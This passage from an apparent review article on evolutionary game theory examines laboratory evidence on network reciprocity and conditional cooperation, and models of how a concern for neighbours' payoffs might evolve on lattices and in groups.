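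Other experiments had similar results. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reports that people on rings of 18 players reacted to earlier cooperation and not to their neighbours' earnings. *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) reports 113 online experiments, some with artificial players who always contributed everything or nothing. People lowered their contributions next to low contributors as readily as they raised them next to high contributors, and the positive effects reached only direct neighbours.

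Conditional cooperation is hard to reconcile with a fixed concern for others. In the Plön game, cooperating costs a player €0.40 and gives each neighbour €0.30, whatever the neighbours do. A player who gave a constant weight to their neighbours' income would therefore find cooperation equally attractive whether none or four of their neighbours cooperated. But people who had just cooperated responded to the number of cooperating neighbours.

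The models also assume that players respond to strategies further away in the network than people did in these experiments. Moody conditional cooperators react only to their direct neighbours. In the standard model, a player reacts to its neighbours' payoffs, which depend on the strategies of players up to two steps away. Under the weighted rule, the neighbours' scores also include the payoffs of their own neighbours, so a player reacts to strategies up to three steps away.

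The weighted rule isn't needed to explain why some people kept cooperating in the Zaragoza experiment, although the experiment's payoffs correspond to T = 10/7 (about 1.43), at which cooperators die out in the plain model but survive at u = 0.5. In the earlier experiment, cooperation was about as common when the computer rearranged the neighbours every round, which prevents the clusters that both models rely on. According to *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), a simulated population of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, in the mix observed in experiments, reaches the same level of cooperation on very different networks and on no network at all.

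Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, used the laboratory rules to calculate how much neighbours affect cooperation. If people acted independently, about 28 per cent would cooperate. Responding to the share of neighbours who cooperate adds about 7 percentage points on any network. Responding to the number who cooperate instead adds about half a percentage point for each additional neighbour. Mittal and colleagues conclude that evolutionary rules do not describe people's decisions in the laboratory.

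### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

Hiding earnings is a better test of whether they matter. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. In each game, two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator 0. Eighty participants could see their neighbours' choices and earnings, while the other 64 could see only the choices.

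Cooperation followed much the same course in both treatments, starting at about 50 per cent and falling to around 30 per cent within ten rounds. But in the study's statistical model, a payoff gap of 10 points raised the odds of switching by about 30 per cent when earnings were hidden and by about 90 per cent when they were visible. Visible earnings also made people slightly less cooperative.

Grujić and Lenaerts interpret this as evidence that people imitate more successful neighbours when they can see their earnings, but acknowledge that large gaps in earnings may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. Even in this experiment, a player's own habit mattered far more than the neighbours did. Having cooperated in the previous round raised the probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by less than 3.

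An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007), which Grujić and Lenaerts describe, is closer to the question of averages. Some participants saw each neighbour's payoff, and others saw only the average payoffs of the cooperators and the defectors around them. The two groups behaved the same way. The second group saw an average for each strategy, not the neighbourhood average P̄, and both groups had some information about payoffs, so the result does not show that payoffs are irrelevant or that people use P̄.

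Imitation itself is also open to doubt on networks. The model in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* has players consider alternatives to their own strategy instead of copying others, partly because a strategy that works well for one player may work badly for another with different partners. On a network, neighbours always have at least partly different partners.

### The threshold b/c > k in the laboratory

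Some experiments suggest that networks do affect cooperation. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) report high and stable cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. When it did not, or when they shuffled the players, cooperation declined. This condition matches the weak-selection threshold for own payoff under death-birth updating.

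If people followed death-birth updating with u = 0.5, the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio for four neighbours would be 2.5 or lower, so cooperation should be stable at a ratio of 4. Rand and colleagues found that cooperation declined when the ratio only equalled the number of neighbours, which suggests that people give their neighbours' payoffs little weight, if any.

Even the agreement with own payoff is uncertain. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs that gave a ratio of 5 with four neighbours, so they expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. They observed 30 to 40 per cent, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. They note that the Zaragoza experiment also met the condition and had little cooperation. A test of u based on thresholds would therefore first need a threshold that holds reliably in the laboratory.

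### How to measure the weight

No published experiment appears to have estimated u. The lattice experiments described here could not have fully tested the weighted rule, because a player comparing scores under it needs to know the average payoff of each neighbour's neighbours. Participants in the Plön experiment saw the earnings of their four neighbours but had no information about the other 11 players in the group.

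*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* recommends experiments that control what information players have, or record what information they ask for, to find out which rules people use. To test the weighted rule, participants would need to see both a neighbour's own earnings and the average earnings around that neighbour. Researchers could then add random bonuses, sometimes to a neighbour's earnings and sometimes to the earnings of the players around it, without changing anyone's strategy. If people copy according to the weighted score, raising the average by one point should affect copying u/(1 − u) times as much as raising the neighbour's own earnings by one point. At u = 0.2 the effect would be a quarter as large, and at u = 0 there would be none.

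To measure a preference for others' income, researchers would need to vary how much cooperating benefits neighbours while holding constant the player's own cost and what the player sees of others' earnings. To study sharing, Wu and Yang suggest an online experiment in which a computer redistributes the payoffs. This would test whether people cooperate more when they have to share, but it would not show how much weight people voluntarily give to their neighbours' payoffs, because the researchers would choose the weight.

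## Whether a concern for neighbours' payoffs can evolve

In almost every model so far, the modeller fixes the weight on neighbours' payoffs. Xiong and colleagues gave players different weights but tied each weight to a position in the network, so no player could pass one on. Concern for others faces a harder test if it has to spread by itself. Suppose some players score by their own payoff and others by the weighted rule, and players can inherit or copy the way of scoring. Which way of scoring spreads depends largely on how success is measured. If success is measured by own payoff, concern for others has to raise a player's own payoff to spread, but if it is measured by the weighted score, a player can succeed while earning less.

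### Self-regarding against other-regarding players

Wang and Szolnoki set up this contest on a square lattice of 300 × 300 players, who play the public goods game in groups of five. Each player either contributes or defects, and is either self-regarding or other-regarding, which makes four types. The model multiplies the contributions of self-regarding cooperators by r₀ and those of other-regarding cooperators by r₁, so one kind can be more productive than the other. A player who copies a neighbour adopts both the neighbour's strategy and preference.

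Each player uses its own criterion for the comparison. A self-regarding player compares its own payoff with the neighbour's, while an other-regarding player compares two weighted scores, in which the co-players' average payoff has weight u.

Other-regarding cooperators can win this contest even when they are less productive, while other-regarding defectors die out. For some values of r₀ and r₁, the other three types coexist by invading one another, and raising r₀ can then lower the total share of cooperators.

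A calculation for random groups in a very large population, without a lattice, helps to explain these results. Take a self-regarding defector and an other-regarding cooperator. In the same group, the cooperator earns 1 − r₁/5 less than the defector would, and the defector sees exactly this gap. By the cooperator's yardstick, the cooperator is ahead by r₁/5 − (1 − u). Each is equally likely to copy the other when the two leads are equal, which gives Wang and Szolnoki's boundary, r₁ = 5(1 − u/2). The same comparison settles the other contests:

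| Contest | Cooperators gain if | At u = 0.5 | At u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding cooperators and self-regarding defectors | r₀ > 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other-regarding cooperators and self-regarding defectors | r₁ > 5(1 − u/2) | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Self-regarding cooperators and other-regarding defectors | r₀ > 5(1 − u/2) | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Other-regarding cooperators and other-regarding defectors | r₁ > 5(1 − u) | 2.5 | 0 |

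The more productive of two kinds of cooperator gains at any u. Two kinds of defector earn the same, so neither gains on the other. Other-regarding defectors disappear because they give up defecting more readily than self-regarding ones. At u = 1, they always rate a cooperator above another defector.

The table also contains a cycle. If r₁ is above its boundary and r₀ lies between r₁ and 5, self-regarding cooperators displace the less productive other-regarding ones, self-regarding defectors displace self-regarding cooperators, and other-regarding cooperators displace self-regarding defectors. With u = 1, K = 0.5, r₁ = 3 and r₀ = 3.5, the population cycles around a mixture with 21 per cent defectors. Raising r₀ to 4.5 increases the defectors' share to 62 per cent, because the more productive self-regarding cooperators displace the other-regarding cooperators, the only players who can drive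 out defectors.

On the lattice, self-regarding cooperators can also disappear if r₀ is too low for them to withstand defectors. This is probably how other-regarding cooperators win with a lower r₁.

### Success by one's own yardstick

Other-regarding players in this model can spread without earning more. At u = 1 and r₁ = 3, an other-regarding cooperator earns 0.4 less per group than a defector in the same position. With K = 0.5, the defector copies the cooperator with a probability of 31 per cent, but the cooperator copies the defector with a probability of only 23 per cent, because the defector is doing worse by the cooperator's measure of fitness. Other-regarding cooperators therefore increase. At u = 0.5, the cooperator copies the defector with a probability of 45 per cent, and defectors increase instead.

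The boundary 5(1 − u/2) lies halfway between 5, where contributing starts to raise the contributor's own payoff, and 5(1 − u), the threshold when everyone uses the weighted score. If all players compared their own payoffs, the boundary would be 5 at every u, and a concern for others would make no difference. In this model, the concern makes cooperators less tempted to defect but does not raise their own payoffs. People may well hold on to moral convictions in this way, but it is a poor description of genes, whose spread depends on how many offspring their carriers have.

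A different problem arises if a copied player's score depends on that player's own weight, as in the 2025 model of Wang, Sun and Chen, where players copy weights as well as strategies. A high weight then raises the score of a player who earns less than its neighbours and lowers the score of one who earns more. Under the weighted rule, this kind of copying would probably favour weights that bring each player's score close to the larger of P and P̄. On the square lattice, scoring every player by the larger of the two supported less cooperation than scoring by the plain mean.

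### Inherited friendliness

In *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013) model agents who inherit a "friendliness" ρ between 0 and 1. Each agent chooses the action that maximises (1 − ρ) times its own payoff plus ρ times the payoff of its partners, but its number of offspring depends only on its own payoff. An agent that earns less because it cares about others therefore leaves fewer descendants, so the model does not assume the advantage it is meant to explain.

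The agents live on a 30 × 30 grid with 40 per cent of the sites empty and play a strict prisoner's dilemma with up to eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 1.1 and being exploited −1. In every period, all agents choose their best response to their neighbours' last actions. Then an average of 5 per cent of them die, and offspring of the survivors replace them. A parent's chance of reproducing is proportional to its total payoff plus 8, a constant that prevents negative values. An agent with five neighbours has a reproductive fitness of 13 if all six cooperate, 8 if all six defect, and 3 if it alone cooperates.

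With these payoffs, an agent with friendliness ρ below about 0.05 always defects, and one with ρ above about 0.48 always cooperates. In between, an agent cooperates if enough of its neighbours do. An agent with five neighbours needs four of them to cooperate if ρ = 0.2, but only one if ρ = 0.4.

The simulations began with only selfish defectors. When offspring settled on the empty site closest to their parent, average friendliness stayed low for a long time, then rose within a few generations, and most agents began to cooperate. When offspring settled at random, selfishness prevailed. Grund and colleagues also varied the probability of settling nearby and found the same abrupt shift at temptations up to about 1.3, if enough offspring stayed close.

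The shift is sudden because actions change much faster than friendliness. An agent friendly enough to cooperate unconditionally normally does badly and dies without offspring. But if it is born among moderately friendly agents, some of them respond by cooperating, then their neighbours do, and soon the whole neighbourhood earns more. Offspring who settle nearby inherit the friendliness and share these gains. Offspring who move away mostly meet defectors, and their parents lose the protection of friendly neighbours.

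In these simulations, selection by own payoff can turn a mild concern for neighbours' payoffs into a strong one, but the mild concern comes from mutation. One newborn in twenty has a mutated friendliness ρ. With a probability of 0.8 the new value lies between 0 and the parent's value, and otherwise between the parent's value and 1. Grund and colleagues chose this rule to push friendliness down, but on average it does so only above 0.2 and pushes friendliness up below that. A later account in *Economics 2.0* (2013) confirms that a slight average weight of about 0.2 creates conditional cooperation before the shift to strong concern.

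Friendliness also differs from the weight u in how it counts partners' payoffs. Grund and colleagues define the second part of the utility as the partners' average payoff, but their formulas for choosing an action add up what the partners earn from their games with the agent. If an agent with five neighbours used its neighbours' average payoff instead, as in the weighted rule, it would start to cooperate conditionally only above ρ = 0.2 and unconditionally only above 0.82. An average weight of 0.2 would then be barely enough to start the process.

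The role of local offspring agrees with a 2013 theorem by Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, which *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) summarises. The theorem concerns people who give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Under random matching, evolution reduces this weight to zero. If people meet others of their own type more often than by chance, the weight settles at a positive value equal to the degree of this assortment. This moral weight differs from a weight on neighbours' payoffs, but offspring who stay near their parents create the same kind of assortment.

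### Egoists and fraternal players side by side

Caring players can also survive without local offspring or copying if players choose for themselves whether to care. *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas* (Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó, 2013) places four types on a square lattice: egoists and fraternal players, each either cooperating or defecting. An egoist counts its own income, while a fraternal player counts half of the joint income from each game. At each step, a random player considers a random type and decides whether to switch based on its own utility, as in Szabó and Szolnoki's model.

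When players can be either egoist or fraternal, low noise leads to universal defection only in prisoner's dilemmas where the loss from being exploited exceeds the temptation (S < −T), rather than in all of them. In the rest, egoist defectors and fraternal cooperators form a chessboard pattern.

Two comparisons explain the pattern. An egoistic defector with four cooperating neighbours has a utility of 4T and would have 4 as a fraternal cooperator, so it does not switch if T is above 1. A fraternal cooperator with four defecting neighbours has a utility of 2(T + S) and would have 0 as any kind of defector, so it does not switch if T + S is positive, which in the donation game means that the benefit exceeds the cost.

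In the simplified lattice game with T = 1.2, every egoist in the pattern earns 4.8 and every fraternal cooperator earns nothing, although the cooperator's utility is 2.4. Szabó and colleagues see an evolutionary advantage in fraternity because it shrinks the region of universal defection. The advantage exists only because players judge each character, egoist or fraternal, by the satisfaction it would bring. If they copied neighbours with higher incomes, the fraternal cooperators would become egoist defectors. Egoists also reduce cooperation compared with a purely fraternal population.

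### When others can see the concern

Most research on the evolution of preferences comes from economics and separates preferences from success, as Grund and colleagues did. Individuals choose according to their preferences, and their own material payoff decides whether those preferences spread. Concern for others can then spread even without a network if partners know about it and treat caring individuals better.

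In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025), each of 10,000 players inherits a weight on the partner's payoff, starting from 0. Partners know each other's weights and play an equilibrium of the game defined by their weighted payoffs. With payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, cooperation evolved when the payoff for mutual cooperation was above 4.

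Above that value, some weights make a player cooperate only with partners who will also cooperate. If mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 4.5, for example, weights between 0.1 and 0.2 have this effect. Such players do better than defectors because they don't cooperate with defectors. But they sometimes fail to coordinate with one another, so players with larger weights, who always cooperate, gradually replace them. Defectors then return, and the cycle repeats. A square lattice raised cooperation only slightly, which suggests that knowledge of others' preferences can sustain cooperation as clusters do elsewhere. Salahshour and Couzin acknowledge that uncertainty about a partner's weight could change the outcome.

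When preferences are visible, evolution can also favour spite. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives the example of two people who draw on a common resource, such as the fish in a lake, where each person's effort lowers the other's returns. Two people who each maximise their own payoff earn 16 each. A newcomer who also wants the other to do badly fishes harder, the other cuts back, and the newcomer earns about 16.02 while the other earns 14.98. Spiteful newcomers can therefore spread among people who care only about their own payoff.

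The same logic determines the sign of the evolving weight in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game* (Cheikbossian and Peña, 2026). Players meet in random groups, know one another's weights and choose how much effort to put into a common project. If their efforts complement each other strongly, a caring player's extra effort encourages the others to do more, and a positive weight evolves. If one person's effort can easily replace another's, extra effort leads the others to do less, and a negative weight evolves.

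In one series of simulated pairs, the weight on the neighbour's payoff settled near 0.17 with strong complementarity and near −0.25 with weaker complementarity. With even weaker complementarity, the population approached −0.67 and then split into types with different weights. The weight was closer to zero in larger groups, because each member has less influence on the rest.

### Why the donation game is a hard case

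In the one-shot donation game, a player with a fixed concern for its partner either always cooperates or always defects, so influence over others' choices cannot help. Grund and colleagues, like Salahshour and Couzin, find conditional cooperators between the weights (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S), where R and P are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the donation game both expressions equal c/(b + c), so there are no conditional cooperators and none of the cascades that started the shift on the grid.

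The simplified lattice game has no conditional cooperators either. At T = 1.2, a player with a weight between 0 and 0.17 on its partner's payoff instead cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators.

Repeated play restores players' influence over each other, because they can make their cooperation depend on what their partner did before. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compared two ways of learning. Selfish learners adopt a new strategy only if it raises their own payoff. The others mostly try to raise the pair's total payoff when both players earn about the same, and to reduce the difference when they don't.

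With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs, whereas most pairs with at least one alternative learner cooperated. When the ways of learning competed on long-run own payoff, selfish learning won if players changed their way of learning about as often as their strategies, but it lost ground in many games if they changed it more slowly.

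The lattice models of the weighted rule contain no conditional strategies, since each player takes the same action towards all its neighbours and remembers nothing. If reproduction follows own payoff in such a model, only assortment can support a concern for neighbours' payoffs. Suppose players in the donation game choose the action that maximises their own weighted score, so that those with a high enough u always cooperate and the others always defect. Caring players then get the same payoffs as ordinary cooperators would, and uncaring players the same as ordinary defectors, so the concern spreads exactly when cooperation would spread without it.

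On a large square lattice with death-birth updating and weak selection, where a player's offspring or imitators always end up next to it, a concern for neighbours' payoffs can spread through the payoffs of those who have it only if the benefit exceeds four times the cost. If everyone already gave neighbours' average payoff a weight of 0.5 and copied by the weighted score, a benefit-to-cost ratio above 2.5 would be enough to favour cooperation. For ratios between 2.5 and 4, the weighted rule would favour cooperation, but the concern could not spread.
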